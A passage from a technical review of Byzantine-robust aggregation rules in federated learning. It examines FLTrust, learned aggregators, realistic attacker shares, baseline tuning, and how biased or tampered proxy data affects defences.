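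A basic adaptive test can take little computation. *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation each have a single number that sets the strength of the attack. The testing library *ByzFL* (2025) includes adaptive versions of both, called Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM. The same approach would work for a learned rule. The tester would run the trained network on false updates of different strengths and keep the one that moves the result furthest from the honest mean. Adjusting one number is still a much weaker attack than a full search, so passing this test would be only a minimum requirement.

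### How many attackers to expect

Most experiments on learned rules include tests in which at least a fifth of the clients are malicious, and several include tests with 40% or more. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that 1% to 10% is more realistic when the server samples its clients at random from a large population. Attackers must control real devices, and the server doesn't select most of these in any given round.

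In their example, a server picks ten of 100 clients each round. They calculate that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four of its clients picked in a given round. The exact figure is 69 if the server never picks the same client twice in a round.

The same arithmetic applies to the selection-aware attack on Krum, which used three malicious clients among the ten sampled in every round. An attacker would have to control 30 of the 100 clients to average three per round. An attacker who controlled ten would have at least one client in about 67% of rounds, but three or more in only about 6%. Subramanian and colleagues also tested a single malicious client in each round, and attack success under Krum still reached 98.17%. One client per round is the average for an attacker who controls 10% of the population, although a real attacker would have none in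 about a third of rounds.

Mouri and colleagues acknowledge that controlling 20% of a million clients would mean compromising 200,000 devices, and that coordinating them would be difficult. They argue that the attack is still practical with malware that acts alone on each device. They support this with examples of past malware campaigns and a hypothetical attack on a keyboard app, but cite no documented attack on a federated system.

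The range of 1% to 10% makes little sense for a small federation in which every client takes part in every round. Well-guarded organisations are hard to breach, which may keep the number of attackers low, but those few can still be a large share of the clients.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested backdoors at their lower shares and found that success depended much more on the dataset than idealised tests suggest. On Texas100, a dataset of tabular records, one attack remained effective while three others were much weaker. Several attacks still succeeded on images and text. All of these tests used FedAvg without a robust rule, so they don't show which aggregation rule defends best against these attacks. The published results also leave out untargeted attacks.

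A learned rule has less room to improve on the alternatives when a smaller share of clients is malicious. In the label-flipping tests on CIFAR-10, for example, FedLAW (2026) had a much smaller lead over Bulyan with 10% malicious clients than with 40%.

Real deployments may not use robust rules at all. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen, Zhao and colleagues list, only three name a robust rule among their security features, in each case a hand-designed one. IBM's platform has Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the open-source framework Flower have Krum and Bulyan.

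### Choosing and tuning the baselines

How much better a learned rule looks depends partly on what researchers compare it with. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 fixed-formula defences in 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training method and data split. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, under attacks on the updates themselves.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4 | 57.2 |
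| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 |

On MNIST, Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did worse on average than no defence, so a new rule can beat all three and still be of little use. The median is a harder baseline, but *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* omits it. The paper does include FoolsGold, which failed to run on CIFAR-10 in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark because its settings didn't suit that dataset.

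Attacks need tuning as well. With the standard formula for its strength, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* reduced average accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6% on MNIST, but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the strength needs manual adjustment. Withstanding the untuned attack on CIFAR-10 is therefore very weak evidence that a defence is robust.

When rules need an estimate of $f$, the choice of estimate can determine which rule does best in a comparison. Chen, Zhang and Huang showed that overestimating $f$ lowers accuracy, so setting the trimmed mean for 40% attackers and then testing it with 10% would put it at an unfair disadvantage. Parsa and colleagues avoided this by using the true share of attackers for Krum, the trimmed mean and their own method. A fuller comparison would also give every rule the same wrong estimate and measure how much accuracy each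 one loses.

A fair comparison gives every rule that relies on trusted proxy data the same amount of it. Otherwise, a rule may win because its server has more examples rather than because it uses them better. *FedGuard* gives each competing rule that uses such data a dataset as large as its own.

Results also depend on which training round is measured, because accuracy and attack success can change sharply from one round to the next, as they did for constrain-and-scale under Krum. Chen, Zhao and colleagues recommend averaging attack success over the last tenth of training and reporting how much it varies, along with the model's ordinary accuracy over the same rounds.

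## Biased and tampered proxy data

In nearly all the experiments described so far in which the server had proxy data, the examples had correct labels and came from the same distribution as the test set. A real server's data may contain far too many examples of one class, or someone may have deliberately altered it. Several papers measure the effect of class imbalance. There is much less evidence about deliberate tampering, so its effects must mostly be inferred from how each rule uses the proxy data.

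### How FLTrust works

FLTrust is a hand-designed rule, so its results show what proxy data can do without any fitting. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server train the global model on its own small dataset in every round, just as a client would. This gives a reference update, $\Delta_0$. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, with negative values set to zero:

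$$T_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right).$$

The server then rescales every client update to the length of the reference and averages the results, weighted by trust:

$$\text{FLTrust} = \frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\sum_j T_j}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_i\,\frac{\Delta_i}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}.$$

Suppose the reference is (1, 0), two honest clients send (3, 4) and (0.8, −0.6), and an attacker sends (−100, 0). The trust scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 0. After rescaling, the honest updates are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and their weighted average is (0.71, 0). The attacker has no effect, and the greater length of the first client's update doesn't increase its influence.

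The result is never longer than the reference. If any client has a positive score, the result also points less than 90 degrees away from the reference, however many clients are malicious. Attackers can still push the model in a direction nearly perpendicular to the reference. If every client sent the same vector at 89 degrees to the reference, each would score only 0.017, but dividing by the total score would restore the vector to full length.

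Setting negative scores to zero is essential. On MNIST with $q = 0.5$, a version that kept them had 28% error without an attack and at least 90% under every attack tested. Rescaling mattered mainly against a backdoor attack that enlarges its updates, where the error was 94% without rescaling and 5% with the full method.

Cao and colleagues also give a convergence theorem that allows any number of malicious clients. It covers strongly convex losses and assumes that the server's data comes from the same distribution as the clients' data. The theorem bounds the distance from the best model by a starting term that is multiplied by $1-r$ in every round, plus a lasting error that shrinks as the proxy dataset grows. This is useful only if $r$ is positive, where

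$$r = 1 - \left(\sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 2\alpha L + 24\alpha\,\delta\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes, $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves, and $\delta$ is an error from limited proxy data. The square root is meant to bound the factor by which one exact gradient step multiplies the distance. That factor is at least $1-\alpha L$, so the bracket is at least $1+\alpha L$ and $r$ is negative. The bound therefore grows each round and guarantees nothing, so the case for FLTrust rests on its experiments.

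### What 100 examples can do

In most of Cao and colleagues' tests, the server had 100 examples and 20% of the clients were malicious. The next table gives CIFAR-10 error rates in per cent. Each attack column is named after the rule that the attack was built to defeat.

| | No attack | Attack on trimmed mean | Attack on Krum | Attack on FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 18 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
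| Median | 25 | 75 | 64 | 82 |
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 72 | 52 | 69 |
| Krum | 54 | 51 | 90 | 58 |
| FedAvg | 16 | 81 | 24 | 90 |

FLTrust had by far the lowest error under every attack, and its error was only two points higher than FedAvg's when there was no attack. Across all six datasets, its error under untargeted attacks was at most four points higher than FedAvg's error without an attack.

The 100 examples were too few to train a good model by themselves. On MNIST with $q = 0.5$, a model trained only on the server's data had 21% error, compared with 5% for FLTrust. A small sample gives a rough idea of which way the model should move, and the clients' updates supply the detail. Cao and colleagues varied the sample from 50 to 500 examples on the same dataset and found that 100 were enough, since larger samples reduced the error only slightly.

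Since FLTrust doesn't compare clients with each other, it can also withstand a malicious majority. On MNIST with $q = 0.5$, it tolerated up to 90% malicious clients under existing attacks. Under the attack built for FLTrust, the highest share it tolerated ranged from 40% on phone sensor readings to over 60% on evenly split MNIST.

That attack is a real adaptive test, since the attacker knows the reference update and every honest update. But the attacker takes only 100 steps to search for each false update, trying one random direction per step in a model with very many parameters. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

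### Too many examples of one class

Data collected by hand for the server may easily have the wrong mix of classes. To measure the effect, Cao and colleagues took a growing share of the server's examples from one class and spread the rest over the others. In a ten-class dataset, a share of 10% is balanced. The table gives FLTrust's error in per cent, first without an attack and then under the worst of four untargeted attacks. All three datasets use $q = 0.5$.

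| Share from one class | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 80 |
| MNIST, worst attack | 6 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 90 | 90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 11 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, worst attack | 14 | 14 | 16 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18 | 18 | 18 | 21 | 90 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, worst attack | 20 | 20 | 27 | 68 | 90 | 90 |

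FLTrust worked well when 40% of its 100 proxy examples came from one class, which left about seven for each of the other nine. A random sample of 100 would rarely contain even 20 examples of one class.

Above 40%, a serious problem could go unnoticed. On Fashion-MNIST at 60%, the error without an attack was 15%, only four points above the balanced case. Under attack it was 90%, the same as a model that predicts one class for every image. The attack built for Krum was enough to cause this, so the attackers didn't need to know that the server used FLTrust. Good accuracy without an attack is therefore weak evidence that the proxy data is adequate.

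In 2026, Mouri and colleagues repeated the test on Purchase-100, a dataset of customer transactions with 100 classes. They used their XFED attack and made 20% of the clients malicious.

| Share from one class | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under XFED |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73.9 | 65.1 |
| 30% | 71.5 | 61.6 |
| 50% | 68.5 | 58.3 |
| 70% | 61.9 | 47.1 |
| 90% | 60.2 | 43.1 |

Mouri and colleagues use 10% as their balanced setting, but a balanced set with 100 classes would have only 1% from each. With 100 examples, even the first row leaves at least nine classes with no examples, and the last row leaves at least 89. Surprisingly, FLTrust still reached 60% accuracy without an attack. The decline was gradual, unlike the sudden failures in the 2020 tests. The datasets, models and attacks all differ, so there is no single level of imbalance at which FLTrust becomes unsafe.

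The same paper also reports results for rules that need no proxy data. Under XFED on this dataset, Multi-Krum kept 57.1% accuracy, the median 35.8% and the trimmed mean 30.4%. FLTrust was about level with Multi-Krum when half of its proxy examples came from one class, and ten points below it when 70% did. Biased proxy data can thus remove FLTrust's advantage over Multi-Krum, but even at 90%, FLTrust did better than the median and the trimmed mean.

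### Data kept from earlier training

A company that trains a model centrally and then refines it on users' devices already has suitable proxy data. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, tested this arrangement on sketches of ten objects. The server kept 1,000 examples from central training, 100 per class, and ten clients with heterogeneous data then trained only the last layer.

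Malicious clients added a small white pattern to 20% of their training images and labelled those images "donut". The table shows the backdoor's success rate after 50 rounds and the attackers' share of the total weight, both in per cent.

| Malicious clients | Attack success, FedAvg | Attack success, FLTrust | Attackers' weight, FedAvg | Attackers' weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.9 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 18.2 |
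| 50% | 31.3 | 4.0 | 50.1 | 26.6 |
| 100% | 54.7 | 50.2 | 100 | 100 |

Without an attack, the model gave the attacker's answer on about 0.4% of triggered images. With half the clients malicious, FLTrust kept the rate close to that level without a measurable loss of ordinary accuracy. It didn't stop the attack completely, and the attack's success rate was still rising at the end, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50.

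The trust scores help explain both results. Honest clients scored 0.38 to 0.43 on average and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29, including in tests with label flipping. No client scored zero, because malicious clients trained mostly on clean images and their updates largely agreed with the reference. FLTrust reduced the attackers' influence without excluding them, so it could do little when there were no honest clients to outweigh them.

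These conditions favoured the defence. The server's examples came from the same distribution as the evaluation images, and the attackers did not try to evade FLTrust. Perifanis and Pavlidis also ran each configuration only once. They expect trust scores to be noisier when the server's data differs from the clients', which is likely if users' data changes after central training ends.

### Learned weights and a skewed class mix

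Learned weights can also depend heavily on the class mix of the proxy data. In 2025, *FedLWS* tested FedLAW (2023) with long-tailed proxy data, in which a few classes have many examples and the others have few. The test set was balanced, and there were no attackers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with FedAvg for comparison. A lower $\alpha$ means more heterogeneous clients.

| | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, α = 100 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-100, α = 100 |
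|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLAW (2023), balanced proxy data | 64.8 | 81.3 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| FedLAW (2023), long-tailed proxy data | 56.9 | 76.7 | 27.6 | 36.6 |
| FedAvg | 61.0 | 76.0 | 36.7 | 41.5 |

Changing only the class mix of the proxy data lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 7.9 points. On CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous clients, FedLAW went from 3.7 points ahead of FedAvg to 4.1 points behind, so a server with such data would have done better to ignore it and use FedAvg's plain average.

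The losses were larger with heterogeneous clients, as one would expect. If the proxy data consists mostly of cats and dogs, the fitted weights favour clients with many cats and dogs. This shift in weight changes the model little when the clients are nearly alike, as at $\alpha = 100$, so the remaining loss there may come from a badly fitted shrinking factor, $\gamma$.

*FedLWS* proposes a rival method that uses no proxy data, so showing this weakness helped its case. The original FedLAW paper reported a smaller drop in accuracy, from 79.4% to 77.1%, in a comparable test with nearly identical clients. The two papers reported about the same accuracy for FedLAW with long-tailed data, so most of the difference between the drops comes from its accuracy with balanced data.

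The number of examples per class may also matter. The proxy dataset in these experiments had 200 examples, which is 20 per class on CIFAR-10 but only two per class on CIFAR-100. *FedLWS* suggests this as one reason FedLAW did relatively well on CIFAR-10 but fell behind FedAvg on CIFAR-100 even with balanced data.

### Who could tamper with proxy data

Proxy data gives attackers ways in besides controlling clients, and three groups of people could use them.

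A data supplier, such as a company that sells labelled data or a website that offers it for download, can alter examples before the server receives them. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the data this way, and recommend that the server operator's employees produce and label the examples instead.

An **insider** can defeat that precaution, because the insider may be one of those employees or may change a few labels after the operator has checked the data. Leaking the data is less dangerous. The attack that Cao and colleagues built for FLTrust already assumes that attackers know the reference update, and it raised the error only a little when the data was balanced. Attackers who know the reference update can aim for a high trust score, but only by sending updates that mostly agree with it. Suppose three of ten clients are malicious and honest clients score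 0.4. If the attackers' updates score 0.6, they get 39% of the weight but can push the model perpendicular to the reference update by only about 0.31 of that update's length.

**Clients** can tamper with the data if they supply it, as when an operator asks volunteers to donate examples. If everyone donates equally and 20% of donors are malicious, the malicious donors control 20% of the proxy data, and the server again depends on most participants being honest. The meta-Stackelberg defence has a less obvious version of this problem, because malicious clients could influence the images its server reconstructs from their updates.

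Proxy datasets are small, so an attacker with access to one needs to change very little. FLTrust's usual dataset has 100 examples, so controlling 20% of it means changing only 20. Getting access may be much harder than infecting a phone, however.

The attacker may need even fewer changes to damage a single class. In a balanced set of 100 examples with ten per class, six false labels are 6% of the set but can be a majority of one class. Perifanis and Pavlidis had malicious clients relabel circles as donuts under FedAvg and found that the damage depended on the share of false labels within the class. Attackers with half of the total weight had no effect when they held only 21% of the circles. Attackers with a third of the weight and 64% of the circles made the model misclassify 12.6% of the test circles as donuts. The false labels were in client data, but a model fitted to proxy data would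 probably respond similarly.

### What tampering corrupts

The effect of tampering depends on how the rule uses its data.

| Rule | What the proxy data determines | Effect of replacing bad data |
|---|---|---|
| FedLAW (2023), FedAOT | The loss to which the server fits the weights | Later rounds use the correct loss |
| FLTrust | The reference update | Later rounds use a correct reference |
| Attack-adaptive aggregation, DeepSet-TM | The examples from which the network learns | None until the server retrains the network |
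| FedStrategist, FedReason | The accuracy that guides the choice of rule | Later choices improve, though past rewards or notes may mislead |
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum, FedLAW (2026) | Nothing during aggregation | Not applicable |

With **fitted weights**, tampered proxy data can make attackers' models appear more useful than honest ones. Suppose five of 100 proxy examples carry a backdoor trigger and the attacker's label. An honest client's model that classifies every clean example correctly gets 95 right, while an equally good model with a working backdoor gets all 100. The server would shift weight towards the attackers, and an accuracy check on the same data would also favour them. The same error could occur in FedReason when its language model tests candidate models on the proxy data.

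With **FLTrust**, the same five examples would add a small component in the backdoor's direction to the reference update, so honest clients would score slightly lower and attackers slightly higher. The reference update's length also sets the length of every client's contribution, so examples that produce very large gradients would make each round's step too long.

With an aggregation network, the server decides which simulated clients count as malicious, so a supplier of proxy data can't change that directly. But if the supplier hides a trigger in the examples, the simulated honest clients will also train on it, and the network may learn to treat updates with that backdoor as genuine. DeepSet-TM learns the correct answer for each set of client replies from the labels in the proxy data, so false labels can teach it to give a wrong answer even when all the clients are right. Its trimming step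 doesn't help, because it removes unusual replies and here the replies are honest.

A brief, non-exhaustive search found no experiment that poisons a learned aggregator's proxy data and compares the result with the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. The closest evidence comes from tests of skewed data, which probably understate the danger of poisoning because skewed data still has correct labels.

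### A worked example of tampering

The following example is an original illustration and does not come from any of the papers. The model has one parameter, whose correct value is 1. Every honest client returns a model at 1 and every attacker returns one at −1. The server uses squared loss, and someone has altered a share $\rho$ of its proxy examples so that their loss is lowest at −1 instead of 1. The average proxy loss is then

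$$L(w) = (1-\rho)(w-1)^2 + \rho\,(w+1)^2,$$

which is lowest at $w = 1-2\rho$.

Suppose the server fits non-negative weights that sum to one, as FedLAW (2023) does with $\gamma = 1$. If the attackers' total weight is $W$, the aggregated model is $(1-W) - W = 1-2W$. The best fit is $W = \rho$, which puts the model at $1-2\rho$. The number of attackers doesn't matter, as long as there is at least one attacker and one honest client.

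The median behaves in the opposite way. It ignores the proxy data and depends only on which group has more clients.

| | 3 attackers of 10, clean data | 3 attackers of 10, ρ = 0.2 | 9 attackers of 10, clean data | 9 attackers of 10, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| FLTrust, after many rounds | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Plain mean | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

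The fitted model is exactly right with nine attackers and clean proxy data, a case where the median is as wrong as it can be. When there are only three attackers but the proxy data has been tampered with, the median is exactly right and the fitted model is not.

FLTrust takes longer to reach the same point. Its reference update is a step of $\eta\,(1-2\rho-w)$ towards the lowest proxy loss, for some small $\eta$. With one parameter, two updates point either the same way or in opposite directions, so every client scores 1 or 0. Rescaling makes the accepted updates identical to the reference update, so the model moves by that amount. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a model that starts at 0 reaches 0.39 after ten rounds and 0.597 after 50, approaching 0.6.

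If the model starts above 0.6, FLTrust gives weight to the wrong clients. At 0.9, for example, the honest clients' updates correctly point up towards 1, but the reference update points down towards 0.6, so all the honest clients score 0 and all the attackers score 1. If there are no attackers, nobody has a positive score and the formula divides by zero. Perifanis and Pavlidis handle that case by applying the server's own update, which would also take the model to 0.6.

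The learned and hand-designed rules reach the same result because both are designed to minimize proxy loss. Any rule that uses proxy data, learned or not, depends on that data being trustworthy instead of on most clients being honest.

The table also shows that squared loss does little to protect against false examples in the dataset itself. A share $\rho$ of false examples moves the fitted model as far as the same share of attackers would move a plain mean. A single extreme example can make the server give all the weight to the attackers. This happens if 99 of 100 examples have their lowest loss at 1 and the last has its lowest loss at −199, because the average proxy loss is then lowest at −1. One Byzantine client can control a plain average in a similar way, although the fitted model can't move beyond the values that clients send.

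If the server also fits FedLAW's shrinking factor $\gamma$, tampering can work without any malicious clients. With every client at 1 and $\rho = 0.2$, the best fit is $\gamma = 0.6$, which again puts the model at 0.6.

Unlike the model in this example, real models have many parameters, so client updates can correct errors in directions that the proxy data hardly affects. In classification, a few false labels may also lower the model's confidence without changing its predictions. The example's exact values therefore don't carry over to real systems, but the dependence on the dataset does.

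### Limiting the damage

The tested precautions address ordinary defects in the data, not tampering. Balancing the classes helps both FLTrust and FedLAW (2023), and FLTrust needs about 100 examples. Experiments by Cao and colleagues also suggest that the server should use its own update only to judge the clients. When they included that update in the average with a trust score of 1, the error on MNIST under an attack tailored to FLTrust rose from 6% to 94%.

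The server could limit the effect of tampering by using a loss that a minority of false examples can't dominate. In the worked example, absolute loss would put the fitted model at 1 for any $\rho$ below one half, because the best fit would be the median of the examples' preferred values. The server could also split its data by supplier, compute a reference update from each part and take their coordinate-wise median, which would limit the influence of one dishonest supplier among five. Cao and colleagues suggest a related approach that uses a root dataset with several levels of trust, but leave it to future work.

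Another option is to cap each client's weight, as FedLAW (2026) does. With ten clients, three attackers and a cap of 1/7, the attackers can hold at most 3/7 of the weight. Even if all the proxy data is false, the fitted model in the example can't fall below 0.14, whereas without the cap it would fall to −1. At $\rho = 0.2$ the cap makes no difference, because the attackers need only 20% of the weight. The cap also brings back the need for an honest majority. With nine attackers and the same cap, the one honest client can hold only 1/7 of the weight, and the fitted model falls to −0.71 even if the proxy data is clean.

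The server can also compare its main rule's result with that of a rule that doesn't use proxy data. In the worked example, the gap between a median of 1 and a fitted model of 0.6 would be a warning. But the server couldn't tell whether the clients or the proxy data caused the gap. With heterogeneous clients, the results would also differ when nothing was wrong, so the operator would need to know how large a difference is normal.

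### The privacy objection

Mouri and colleagues argue that giving the server a root dataset violates the basic federated learning principle that the server must not store client data. *FedLWS* raises a similar concern about FedLAW (2023).

Cao and colleagues reply that the data doesn't have to come from clients. Google created such a dataset for next-word prediction by having its employees type with Gboard. An operator that needs labelled digits can pay people to write and label some, which is affordable for 100 examples. An operator can also reuse data retained from central training, as in *Federated Art Chase*, without collecting anything new from users. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust when the operator can collect a small trusted dataset, and Multi-Krum when it can't and fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

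The reply answers the objection in principle but makes the published results harder to apply. In their main tests, Cao and colleagues drew the server's examples at random from the clients' clean data and then removed them from the clients. Mouri and colleagues also sampled from the training data. A real server can't do this without violating the clients' privacy. If the operator's employees write the examples instead, they may write about different subjects from the users, or use different words for the same ones. The experiments on skewed data vary only the class mix, so they don't measure the effect of such differences.

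Robust rules can also threaten privacy without proxy data, because most of them require the server to inspect each client's update separately. In a test by Perifanis and Pavlidis, a client took one training step on five private images and sent the resulting update. The server could work out every class among the images, although this required careful tuning and the reconstructed pictures were poor. When the server saw only the average of five or ten clients' updates, its estimate of how many images each class had was no better than an uninformed guess. Secure aggregation gives this kind of protection by cryptographically hiding individual updates from the server, but FLTrust, Krum and the median need to compare those updates.
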